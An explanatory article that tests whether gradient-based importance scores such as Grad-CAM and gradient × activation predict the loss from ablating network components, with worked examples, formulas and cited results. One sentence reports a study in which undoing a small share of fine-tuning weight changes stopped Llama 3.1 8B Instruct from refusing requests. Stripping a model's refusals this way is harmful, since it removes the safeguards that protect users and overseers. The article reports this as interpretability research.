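# Checking Grad-CAM importance rankings of network components against ablation

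## How gradients and ablation each measure importance

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) shows which regions of an image a neural network's prediction depends on. It multiplies numbers inside the network by their gradients, which are rates of change that a computer can calculate quickly. Some researchers now use the same product to rank the network's own parts by importance and remove the lowest-ranked ones. *Towards Faster and More Compact Foundation Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (Ghunaim, Villa and colleagues, 2025) used this ranking to decide which blocks to cut from a model of molecules. Ablation tests a part's importance directly by removing it, running the network again and measuring how much worse it does. This is slow, and the gradient ranking is a faster way to get the same information, if it works.

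### Components, activations and gradients

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for "cat", through a series of calculations. Each step combines numbers from earlier steps using weights set during training. The numbers that a step outputs for a given input are its activations.

Components are the parts of a network that a researcher can score and remove, and they range in size. A neuron outputs one number. A channel, in the convolutional networks that process images, outputs a grid of numbers recording how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the picture. An attention head, in the transformer networks behind chatbots, moves information between positions, for instance from one word of a sentence to another. A layer is a set of such units that work in parallel. A block is a group of layers that the designer repeats, and each copy takes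 in a representation of the input and passes on a refined one.

A component's importance is relative to a target, which the researcher has to choose. The target is usually the score for one class or the loss, which measures how wrong the network is on examples with known answers. The gradient of the target with respect to an activation is how fast the target changes as that activation changes slightly. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the cat score by 0.03, the gradient is 3. Computers find gradients by starting at the target and working backwards through the network, multiplying rates of change. One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the network.

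### What Grad-CAM computes

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for locating the image regions behind a class score. An earlier method, class activation mapping, could do this only for networks with one particular design of final layers, so other networks had to be rebuilt and retrained first. Grad-CAM removed that restriction by using gradients.

The user picks a class c and one convolutional layer. Write $y^c$ for the class score, before the network converts its scores to probabilities, and $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel k at row i and column j of its grid. Each channel gets a weight, which is the gradient averaged over all Z positions in the grid:

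$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The method then multiplies each channel's grid by its weight, adds the grids together, and keeps only the positive part:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a layer has two channels, one for fur with weight 0.5 and one for wheels with weight −0.2. Where the fur channel's value is 4 and the wheel channel's is 1, the map for "cat" has the value 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Where fur is 0 and wheels is 5, the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into zero. The map is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 for the image classifier VGG-16, which software stretches over the photograph as a heatmap.

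The ReLU removes negative values, which tend to mark other objects in the picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the error rate for locating objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They also used the heatmaps to find that a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the images and retrained the classifier, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

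All of this happens at one layer, normally the last convolutional one, where the channels respond to whole object parts but still preserve their locations. The maps located objects progressively worse at layers closer to the input in both VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older classifier. In a 200-layer network, maps from the last set of blocks located the cat and the dog, but maps from earlier sets did not.

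Grad-CAM's formula compares positions within a layer but doesn't put different layers on a common scale, which is a problem for ranking components across a whole network. Turning a map into a single score for a layer or block also takes further choices. The poor maps at shallow layers are a reason not to assume that a method that works at the end of a network works equally well at the start. They don't prove that a ranking of layers would be wrong, since a layer that responds to edges may be essential even if its map doesn't outline a cat.

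*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar et al., 2026), a review of 57 papers on Grad-CAM and its relatives, also raises the more general concern that gradients capture local sensitivity, which need not equal causal contribution. A gradient can be close to zero for a component that the prediction depends on heavily, because the score has levelled off and small changes no longer affect it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) raises the same objection to attribution in language models.

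### Ablation, and the gradient as a prediction of it

Ablation is an intervention in which the researcher changes a component of the network and observes the result. The simplest form sets the component's output to zero, but other replacements can give different results. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary for a behavior. The fall in performance is the component's removal loss. Unless the researcher retrains the network afterwards, removal loss measures how much the existing network depends on that component.

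The term goes back to Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who used it in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition for removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. The gradient shortcut dates from the late 1980s. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted to trim needless units from small networks. The size of a unit's outgoing weights was no guide, they argued, because large weights can cancel each other out further along. So they defined the relevance of unit i as a difference in error on the training set:

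$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i}$$

Computing this takes a complete run through the training set for every unit. To avoid that, they imagined a dial on each unit, set to 1 when the unit works normally and to 0 when it is removed. The exact relevance is the change in error as the dial goes from 1 to 0. They measured only the slope of the error at 1 and assumed that the slope would stay the same as the dial moved to 0.

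Turning the dial scales the unit's activation, so the slope equals the activation times the gradient of the error with respect to it. Gradient × activation therefore predicts the effect of ablating the unit to zero, without requiring any change to the network. If a unit has activation 2 and the cat score has gradient 3 with respect to it, the product predicts that removing the unit will lower the score by 6. The prediction is exact if the score changes linearly with the activation, and curvature makes it less accurate. Grad-CAM uses nearly the same product but first averages the gradient over positions.

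Mozer and Smolensky tried the shortcut on toy problems, and their results anticipated much of what later work found at scale. One network had four inputs, A to D. Input A alone was enough to get every answer right, B and C were partly correlated with the answer, and D was irrelevant. Removal gave A a relevance of 5.36 and the rest values near zero. The slope gave A 0.46 and the rest values within 0.03 of zero. The scales differ, but a ranking uses only the order, and both methods put A far ahead. Below A they disagreed, as removal put D last and the slope put B last. The disagreement hardly matters with values that small, except to someone choosing what to delete from the bottom of the list.

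In another of their examples, which is more worrying, 15 of the 16 possible inputs followed a rule and one was an exception. The network learned to use one hidden unit for the rule and one for the exception. When the target was the plain difference between output and correct answer, the slope was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit, which is the sensible order. Changing the target to the usual squared error gave 0.029 and 0.033, which reversed the ranking even though the network and the jobs of its units were the same. This happened because the gradient of a squared error shrinks towards zero as the output approaches the right answer, and the network had learned the 15 ordinary cases best.

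### Why anyone would settle for the prediction

Gradient rankings are useful because they take far less computation than ablation. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, call the ranking from ablating every component in turn the "oracle". VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its convolutional layers. For a bird-recognition task with nearly 6,000 training images, an oracle ranking over the full set takes about 25 million runs of the network. A gradient ranking on the same images takes about 6,000 forward passes, each with a backward pass. Removing channels one at a time also requires a new ranking after each removal, because the importance of the remaining channels may change. Molchanov and colleagues computed the oracle once, for reference, and otherwise ranked channels by the size of gradient × activation.

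The gap is even wider for language models. *AtP* (2024) notes that a model may have billions of components to score. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of a form of ablation that replaces a component's activation with the one from a contrasting prompt. Estimating the effects of all these replacements takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) states that measuring the effects exactly takes one intervention per component per prompt, but that the gradient estimate misses curvature, the change in the gradient as an activation moves, and its errors can be large.

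Even the exact measurement is incomplete, since it removes components one at a time. If two components do the same job, removing either may have no effect on performance, while removing both severely damages it. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) observe in *Matryoshka attribution* that a full causal account of n components would need a run for every possible combination, 2ⁿ in all. For 30 components, that is more than a billion runs. A list of single-removal losses is the best reference that most researchers can compute, but the word "oracle" somewhat overstates how complete it is.

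### Who uses component rankings

The most obvious users of importance rankings are people who want smaller models. They use the ranking to choose which components to delete, a process called pruning that saves memory and computing time. If the ranking is wrong, they delete components that matter to the network's accuracy and keep ones that don't, so the model loses accuracy or needs extra training to recover it. They usually notice the damage because they test the smaller model before using it. But they may not learn whether the ranking was any good, since retraining can make up for a poor choice.

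Arora and colleagues list other reasons for tracing an output to the components that caused it: auditing a model, editing it and scientific curiosity. In one experiment, they ranked the weight changes that separate Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, from its original version. Undoing the top-ranked 1% was enough to stop the model refusing requests while leaving its abilities intact. Their ranking came from their own training procedure, which takes more computation than a single backward pass. With a bad ranking, an editor changes the wrong weights, and an auditor inspects the wrong components and may clear a model that needed closer inspection. Unlike someone pruning a model, the auditor may have no later test that exposes the error.

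Explanations of single decisions carry similar risks. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a clinician who trusts a diagnosis for the wrong reasons and a developer who tries to fix the wrong fault. They also discuss American lenders, who must by law tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. If software picks the wrong reasons, the applicant gets a false account of the decision.

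### Faithfulness

All these cases concern faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A heatmap that highlights the cat in an image is plausible, but the network may have relied on the sofa. They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already knew how the model reached its answer, they wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose, since every explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some input.

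Measuring the degree is hard because reasonable tests can conflict. One test deletes the evidence that an explanation picks out and checks whether the model's confidence falls. Another keeps only that evidence and checks whether the confidence holds up. Suppose a film review calls the film "awful" twice, and an explanation points to the first "awful". The explanation may pass the second test, because that word alone can be enough to preserve the verdict, but fail the first, because the other "awful" is still there after the deletion. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and conclude that whoever picks a test has to justify the choice.

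The choice is easier to justify for a ranking of components. The ranking implies that removing a component near the top would hurt the network more than removing one near the bottom, which is what matters to someone deciding what to cut. To check this on any network small enough to ablate piece by piece, a researcher can score every component from the gradients, remove each in turn, and see whether the gradient order matches the order of the removal losses.

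## Turning Grad-CAM into a score for a layer or block

Grad-CAM gives a map for one image at one layer, but a ranking needs one number per component that holds across many inputs. Producing that number takes several decisions, most of which can change the ranking. Ghunaim and colleagues, for instance, took the loss as the target, multiplied each activation by its gradient and set negative products to zero. They then averaged the result over each block's units and over the examples, and divided each block's average by the total for all blocks. Each step has alternatives, and since the score stands in for removal loss, it is sensible to judge them by how close they bring the score to that loss.

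### Class score or loss

Selvaraju and colleagues used the class score, but their method works with any output that has a gradient, such as a word in a caption. The class score can overrate a component because a classifier turns its class scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which depends only on the differences between the scores. A component that raises every class score equally doesn't change the probabilities, but it still gets full credit when ranked by the gradient of a single class score.

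Using the probability as the target fixes this, at a price. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derives how the two kinds of map are related. Write $E_c$ for Grad-CAM's map for class c before the ReLU, and $p_k$ for the probability of class k. The map computed from the probability is

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

Anything that a component adds equally to all classes cancels out in the differences. But when the network is almost certain of its answer, every other $p_k$ is close to zero, so the whole map fades. In one of Cai's examples, the image classifier ResNet-18 gave "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The map based on the class score highlighted the animal, but the map based on the probability didn't.

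The usual loss for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Apart from the minus sign, its gradient contains the same sum without the factor $p_c$ in front, so the gradient also shrinks toward zero on examples that the network classifies correctly with confidence. Hard examples therefore dominate the score when it is averaged over a data set. Mozer and Smolensky's rule and exception units changed places for much the same reason. Cai adds the class score to the log-probability, which stops the map from vanishing. When used to rank components, however, this again gives some undeserved credit to components that raise all the class scores together.

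Two scores called "Grad-CAM" may have different targets. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, report implementations that use probabilities instead of the class scores used in the original method.

The loss is still the natural choice for many rankings. Some models have no classes, like the molecular model, which predicts energies and forces. And a researcher who measures removal loss as a rise in the loss wants a score that predicts that rise. But a high class score is good and a high loss is bad, so the steps that follow have to change.

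### Averaging the gradient

Suppose a channel has four grid positions, with activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and gradients (1, −1, −1, −1). If the output stage is linear, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, with the gradients as weights. The channel then contributes 4 × 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4 to the class score, so removing it lowers the score by 4.

Grad-CAM averages the gradients first, which gives the channel a weight of −0.5. Multiplying the activations by −0.5 gives a total of −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so a channel that adds 4 to the class score gets a score of 0. The element-by-element product, gradient × activation, gives 4.

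The error comes from the three positions where the activation is zero. The gradients there describe what would happen if the channel became active in those places, which has nothing to do with removing it. In general, for a grid of Z positions with mean gradient $\bar g$ and mean activation $\bar A$,

$$\sum_j g_j A_j = Z\,\bar g\,\bar A + Z\,\mathrm{cov}(g, A)$$

and Grad-CAM keeps only the first term on the right. The covariance is positive when the channel tends to be active where its gradient is high. In the example the two terms are −2 and 6. Averaging does no harm if the gradient is the same everywhere, but a channel can be useful precisely because it is active in the right places, and averaging discards that information.

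Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, make this argument about heatmaps. A single weight per channel can rescale the channel's grid or reverse its sign, but only as a whole. It can't raise some positions and reverse others, even where the gradients call for it. Their method, HiResCAM, uses the element-by-element product instead. They prove that it is exact for the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in one fully connected layer, meaning a layer that computes each class score as a weighted sum of all the activations:

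$$s_m = \mathbf{w}_m \cdot \mathbf{A} + b_m$$

The gradient of $s_m$ is $\mathbf{w}_m$, so gradient × activation gives the terms that the network adds up. The proof doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers, or earlier layers of any network, and Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for either case.

They also measured how far Grad-CAM's maps were from those terms, using two networks that met the condition and photographs of 20 kinds of object. The average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both on the same network. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero, so the figures measure Grad-CAM's error but don't independently test HiResCAM. An example of such an error came from chest scans, where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Grad-CAM was slightly better at outlining objects,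 with an average overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% on one of the networks. Draelos and Carin suspect that averaging spreads the map beyond the parts the network used and so covers more of the object. That helps with outlining objects but not with scoring components.

Many popular networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, average each channel over its whole grid just before the final layer. Each channel's gradient at the last convolutional layer is then the same at every position, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps. The choice between them may therefore not matter at the layer where people normally use Grad-CAM, but ranking all the layers also requires scores from earlier ones, where the maps can differ.

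Averaging the gradient seems to harm Grad-CAM maps most in shallow layers. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, blurred the half of each image that a map marked as least important and recorded how far VGG-16's confidence fell. With Grad-CAM, it fell by an average of 44.5% for maps from the fourth of the network's five pooling layers, 72.9% for the third and 83.8% for the second. With LayerCAM, which doesn't average the gradient, it fell by 24.3%, 27.3% and 30.8%. These results, like the poor shallow maps that Selvaraju and colleagues found, are for heatmaps and not for component scores.

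For crediting each position in the grid, Cai's analysis favors multiplying gradient by activation at that position over averaging the gradients. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, credits each member of a team with its average contribution over all the orders in which the team could assemble. If the network's response is linear, the Shapley value of a position is the sum of gradient × activation there over all channels. Averaging is still reasonable for producing a picture. Cai points out that gradients in deep networks can be noisy, while activations reliably preserve the layout of the image, so smoothing the gradients keeps more of the dependable information.

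Two well-known variants of Grad-CAM change this step. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) noticed in *Grad-CAM++* that averaging gives low weights to channels that are active in only a few places. In their example, three channels detect parts of an object at 15, 4 and 2 of the 80 positions in a grid. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts fade from the map. Grad-CAM++ drops the negative gradients and sums the rest, using a formula to weight each position separately. Lerma and Lucas computed those weights for 10,000 images and found that nearly all were close to ½, which makes the method practically the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. A few were enormous, including one of about −1.4 million, because the formula divides by a number that can come close to zero. One such outlier could dominate an average over a data set.

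Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed *LayerCAM* to produce reliable maps at different depths. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient if the gradient is positive and by zero otherwise. This gives the right answer for the channel above, but only because that channel has no activations where the gradient is negative. A second channel with the same gradients but activations of (4, 4, 0, 0) adds 4 to the class score at one position and subtracts 4 at another. Removing it would leave the score unchanged, but LayerCAM counts only the positive contribution.

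| Rule | Score for activations (4, 0, 0, 0) | Score for activations (4, 4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradient, signed | −2 | −4 |
| Averaged gradient, then ReLU (Grad-CAM) | 0 | 0 |
| Average with negative gradients set to zero (close to Grad-CAM++, up to scale) | 1 | 2 |
| Positive gradients only, position by position (LayerCAM) | 4 | 4 |
| Element-by-element product, ReLU at each position | 4 | 4 |
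| Element-by-element product, signed sum | 4 | 0 |
| True drop in class score on removal | 4 | 0 |

Only the signed sum of element-by-element products gives the right score for both channels. Grad-CAM's score of 0 is correct for the second channel only by coincidence, since it gives the first channel 0 as well.

### The sign problem

With the loss L as the target, the straight-line prediction for setting an activation f to zero is

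$$\Delta L \approx -f \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

Grad-CAM's ReLU keeps only positive products of activation and gradient. This is right when the target is a class score, because a positive product then marks a unit that supports the class. When the target is the loss, a positive product marks a unit whose removal should lower the loss, so the ReLU keeps the harmful units and gives zero to the useful ones.

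Suppose one unit has activation 2 and gradient −0.5, so removing it should raise the loss by 1. Another has activation 2 and gradient 0.1, so removing it should lower the loss by 0.2. After the ReLU, their scores are 0 and 0.2, so pruning the lower-scoring unit removes the useful one.

Ghunaim and colleagues' formula applies the ReLU to the features multiplied by the gradient of the loss, with no minus sign. They say the ReLU emphasizes features that contribute positively to the prediction. That is true for the gradient of a class score, but with the gradient of a loss, the ReLU keeps the features that increase the loss. Unless their code flips the sign, their score adds up the predicted benefits of removal. Adding a minus sign would fix this, and Mozer and Smolensky's definition of relevance already included one.

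The mistake may matter less in practice than this suggests. For any number x, ReLU(x) = (|x| + x)/2. If a block's products average roughly zero, their average after the ReLU is about half their average absolute value, and flipping the products' signs hardly changes it.

We should expect the products to average out in a trained network. Suppose the output stage multiplies a block's output by a set of weights. Increasing those weights by 1% has the same effect on the prediction as increasing the block's output by 1%. Once training has converged, small changes to the weights no longer change the average loss, so small changes in the size of the block's output don't either. The products, summed over the block and averaged over the training data, therefore come to zero. This holds for every block whose output is weighted this way, however important the block is. A signed score based on the loss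 can therefore be useless for ranking blocks even when it is the correct straight-line prediction.

Molchanov and colleagues used absolute values to get around this tendency. If the product is normally distributed across examples with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8σ. The score then reflects how strongly the loss on individual examples depends on the component, in either direction. They also compared exact rankings by the signed change in loss and by its absolute size, and got better accuracy when they pruned by absolute size. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, scored attention heads the same way and found the absolute value crucial, because otherwise large positive and negative values from different examples cancelled.

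An absolute score, however, doesn't show whether a component helps or harms the model. When Michel and colleagues removed the 96 encoder heads of a translation model one at a time, only eight removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those improved the translations. A perfect absolute score would put those four heads near the top of the list of heads to keep.

It also matters when the absolute value is taken. Molchanov and colleagues and Michel and colleagues first add up the products within a component, so that its units can cancel each other, then take the absolute value for each example before averaging over examples. *AtP* also takes the absolute value for each pair of prompts before averaging, although it tries to estimate the absolute value of the average effect. A component that helps on half the prompts and does equal harm on the other half therefore gets a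 high estimate even though its true value is zero.

Ghunaim and colleagues apply the ReLU earlier still, to each unit separately. If a block has two units with products of 3 and −3, removing the whole block should leave the loss unchanged, but the block scores 3 with the ReLU and would score 6 with absolute values. If whole blocks will be removed, the score should sum the signed products, because the units' effects will also cancel in the ablation.

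### Layer size and normalization

If the loss is linear in the activations, the effect of removing a layer is the sum of the effects of removing its units, so summing is the right choice for signed products. But after a ReLU or an absolute value, an extra unit can only add to the total, and large layers score highly just because they have more units.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units that each change the loss by 0.01 in a random direction, and another has 100 units that each raise it by 0.05. The absolute values sum to 10 for the large layer and 5 for the small one. But the random effects mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.3, so removing the small layer should change the loss about 16 times as much. Layers in real networks can differ in size even more. In VGG-16, the first convolutional layer outputs 64 channels of 224 by 224 positions, or about 3.2 million activations, while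 the last outputs only about 100,000.

Taking the mean over units creates the opposite bias. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, proved that scores multiplying each weight by its gradient add up to the same total at every layer in a simple chain, apart from a correction for constant terms. The same reasoning covers gradient × activation if the layers have no constant terms and use ReLU. Doubling all of any one layer's activations then doubles the output, so all the layers tie. The tie is correct, because zeroing any layer in a chain cuts off the output completely. Dividing by the number of units breaks the tie in favor of smaller layers, so a layer of 1,000 units gets a tenth of the score of a layer of 100.

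Tanaka and colleagues showed how this affects pruning by scoring all the weights of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, once and removing those with the lowest scores. With two existing gradient-based methods, the largest layer lost weights fastest. Under heavy pruning it lost all of them while other layers still had some, so the network could not be trained. Ghunaim and colleagues don't have this problem because all their blocks output the same number of features, so the sum and the mean give the same order.

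Raw scores can also differ in scale from layer to layer for reasons unrelated to importance, and researchers often rescale them. Dividing each block's score by the total for all blocks, as Ghunaim and colleagues do, turns the scores into shares and leaves the order alone. Molchanov and colleagues divide each channel's score by the root of the summed squares for its layer:

$$\hat\Theta_k = \frac{\Theta_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j \Theta_j^2}}$$

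Michel and colleagues also divide head scores by the L2 norm of the scores in their layer. If one layer's channels score 3 and 4 and another's score 0.03 and 0.04, both pairs become 0.6 and 0.8. This normalization may be reasonable for choosing channels to prune across a network, but it is wrong for ranking layers because it erases any evidence that one layer matters more than another.

Heatmap software usually rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 for display, so the average brightness of a finished heatmap doesn't measure the layer's overall contribution. *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the guide to the pytorch-grad-cam library, explains that the library averages the maps when a user selects several layers. Averaging can make the picture steadier, but it mixes the layers that a ranking has to separate.

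### Direct and total effect

In the molecular model, each block passes its output to the next block, and the output stage also receives the outputs of all the blocks, joined into one list. A block's direct effect on the prediction is what it contributes straight to the output stage. Its total effect also includes its effect through later blocks.

Ghunaim and colleagues take the gradient at the joined list. At that point each block's output is just another entry, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if that entry changed and all the others stayed the same. In reality the others wouldn't stay the same, because the later blocks compute their outputs from the earlier ones. If $h_i$ is the output of block i, the total gradient is

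$$\frac{dL}{dh_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} + \left(\frac{\partial h_{i+1}}{\partial h_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{dL}{dh_{i+1}}$$

The first term on the right is the direct part, the only part that the joined list provides. The second term is the influence through the next block and all the blocks after it, because it contains the next block's total gradient.

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose the first of two blocks outputs 2 and the second triples it to 6. The output stage computes 1 × 2 + 2 × 6 = 14. At the joined list, gradient × activation gives the first block 2 and the second 12. But zeroing the first block's output also zeroes the second's, so the prediction falls by 14, while zeroing only the second block lowers it by 12. The total gradient for the first block is 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, and 7 × 2 gives the correct 14.

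The last block has no later blocks to act through, so its direct and total effects are the same. Earlier blocks also act through the blocks after them, so the score can miss more of their effect. Ghunaim and colleagues had this problem with the model's first block, the embedding layer, which turns the raw description of the atoms into features. It got a low score, but they kept it because the next block depends on its output. They were right to overrule the score, and the same objection applies to some degree to every block except the last.

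*AtP* measures how much the direct and total effects of neurons differ in Pythia-12B, a language model, counting each neuron separately at each word of a prompt about a city and its country. At least half had no direct effect, mainly because a neuron at an earlier word can influence the answer only through later components. Among the rest, the median direct effect was 0.77 times the total. Two neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects because later components undid most of what they contributed.

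Direct effects take little compute to calculate exactly, and they are the right measure if only the link between a block and the output stage will be cut. If the whole block will be deleted and the rest of the network run without it, the total effect is needed. The code for the two can differ by just one line. Taking the gradient at the joined list gives the direct effect, while taking it at each block's own output, before the routes divide, gives the total effect.

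## Why the score should predict the loss from removal, and when it does not

A score that uses the right target, the right signs and the total gradient can still rank components in the wrong order, because it treats the gradient as constant while the activation falls to zero. The ranking will be wrong if this approximation is badly off for some components and nearly right for others.

### The straight-line forecast

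Write M for the target, taken here as something that is good when high, such as a class score. Write a for a component's activations, which may be one number or a long list. Changing a by an amount δ changes the target by

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi(\delta)$$

The first term, the gradient times the change in activations, is how much the target would change if it were linear in the activations. The second term measures the curvature in the direction of the activation change. It uses the Hessian H, a matrix of how fast each gradient changes as each activation changes. The remainder Φ is everything the first two terms leave out.

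Ablating the component to zero means setting δ = −a. The first term becomes −a·∇M, so the forecast loss from removal is a·∇M, which is gradient × activation summed over the component's units. Including the curvature term gives a better forecast, at least for small steps:

$$M(a)-M(0)\approx a\cdot\nabla M-\tfrac12\,a^{\top}Ha$$

The same expansion covers attribution patching, where δ is the difference between the component's activations on two prompts.

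A ranking can still be correct despite large errors if they affect all components alike. If every forecast were half the true loss, the order would still be right. Errors can change the order when components differ in curvature. Suppose component A contributes 1 − e^(−a) to the target, which rises steeply at first and then levels off near 1, while component B contributes 0.3b, a straight line. On some input, a = 3 and b = 1.

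| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Forecast from gradient × activation | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Forecast with the curvature term | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| True removal loss | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Someone pruning by gradient × activation would delete A, even though the loss from removing A is three times the loss from removing B. Adding the curvature term ranks the two correctly, but the predicted loss for A is still far too low. The next two terms in the expansion would add 0.22 and 0.17, so the first two terms are not enough for a step this long.

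### Saturation

Component A is saturated, meaning its contribution has levelled off and its gradient is close to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a more extreme example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × activation is zero, even though setting x to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

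The curvature term does not help here, because a flat stretch has no curvature. The layers of image classifiers such as VGG-16 only take weighted sums, pick maximums and apply ReLU, so as an activation moves towards zero, the class score follows straight segments joined at corners. The second derivative is zero on every segment, so the error comes entirely from corners between the activation's present value and zero. Only a target that includes the softmax, such as the loss, adds smooth curvature.

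Saturation is common in transformer attention. An attention head compares a query from one word with a key from each word it can attend to, and a softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose two words have match scores of 8 and 0. The first gets a weight of 0.9997. Setting its key to zero lowers its match score to 0 and its weight to 0.5, a fall of about 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.003.

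*AtP* compared gradient estimates with exact patching in Pythia-12B and found that the estimates ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Replacing these queries and keys often changed the attention weights a lot. *AtP* fixes this by recalculating the softmax exactly with the new query or key and using the gradient only from the attention weights onward. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two extra forward passes. On the city-and-country prompt, this fix accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components.

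*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a related effect, attention self-repair. When one word loses weight, the softmax shifts that weight to the others. This can make the gradients of influential match scores vanish, for instance when the other words carry the same information. The small gradient is then still accurate for single removal, since removing one of two interchangeable words does little harm. The paper's method, GIM, changes how gradients pass through the softmax so that such words still count as important. It therefore measures something broader than the loss from removal.

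The choice of target can also make the gradient zero. Some researchers measure the effect of an ablation by KL divergence, which is how far the network's predicted probabilities move from their original values. The divergence is zero before any ablation and can't be negative, so the intact network is at a minimum. Every gradient is then zero, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, so all components get the same score regardless of their importance.

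A trained network's loss is a milder case, because the signed products average roughly zero over the training data. The average removal loss therefore comes mostly from the curvature term and the remainder.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A component's total effect can be a small difference between two large effects. Suppose an attention head directly adds 10 to the target, and later components respond by subtracting 9. Removing the head then lowers the target by 1. If the gradient overestimates the later response by 10%, making it 9.9, the score predicts a drop of only 0.1, which is ten times too small.

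*AtP* identified this as a separate cause of important components getting low scores, and proposed a remedy called GradDrop. GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer, recalculates every estimate, and repeats this for each layer. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. A component whose effects cancel only when all the layers are included will therefore get a higher score. GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer, and its score is deliberately cautious, not a forecast of the loss from removal.

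On Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the rank of the worst-placed neurons, including the two whose direct effects were several times their total effects. A third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused its poor rank, it must have been between indirect routes. Averaging over many prompts made GradDrop less useful, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

Both remedies are for important components whose gradient-based scores are too low. *AtP* treats unimportant components with high scores as a smaller problem, because it assumes that researchers will check the top of the list by exact patching. Someone pruning a network starts from the bottom of the list, so they are likely to delete the underrated components.

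### Large steps

Halving δ halves the first term of the expansion but quarters the curvature term. The score's predictions should therefore be most accurate for components whose removal is a small change, and less accurate for whole layers, whose removal is a large one. *AtP* describes this as a likely problem and suggests ordinary patching for layers, but tests only neurons and the parts of attention heads.

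Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, also measured larger components. On Pythia-410M, the median relative error of the gradient estimate was 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the residual stream, the running representation that every layer reads and adds to. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 45.6% for the outputs of whole feed-forward layers. A ranking of layers is therefore based on much less accurate estimates than a ranking of heads.

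The error also depends on where a neuron is measured. For neurons in Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% before the activation function and 4.3% after it, where the estimate has one less nonlinearity to approximate. Neurons should therefore be scored on their outputs.

The kind of ablation affects the size of the step too. Zhang and Wang compared setting activations to zero with swapping in activations from other prompts, and zero ablation gave the larger error in four of five combinations of model and test. For GPT-2, the median error was 13.2% with zero ablation and 4.9% with swapping. This is a problem for gradient × activation, which specifically predicts the effect of zero ablation.

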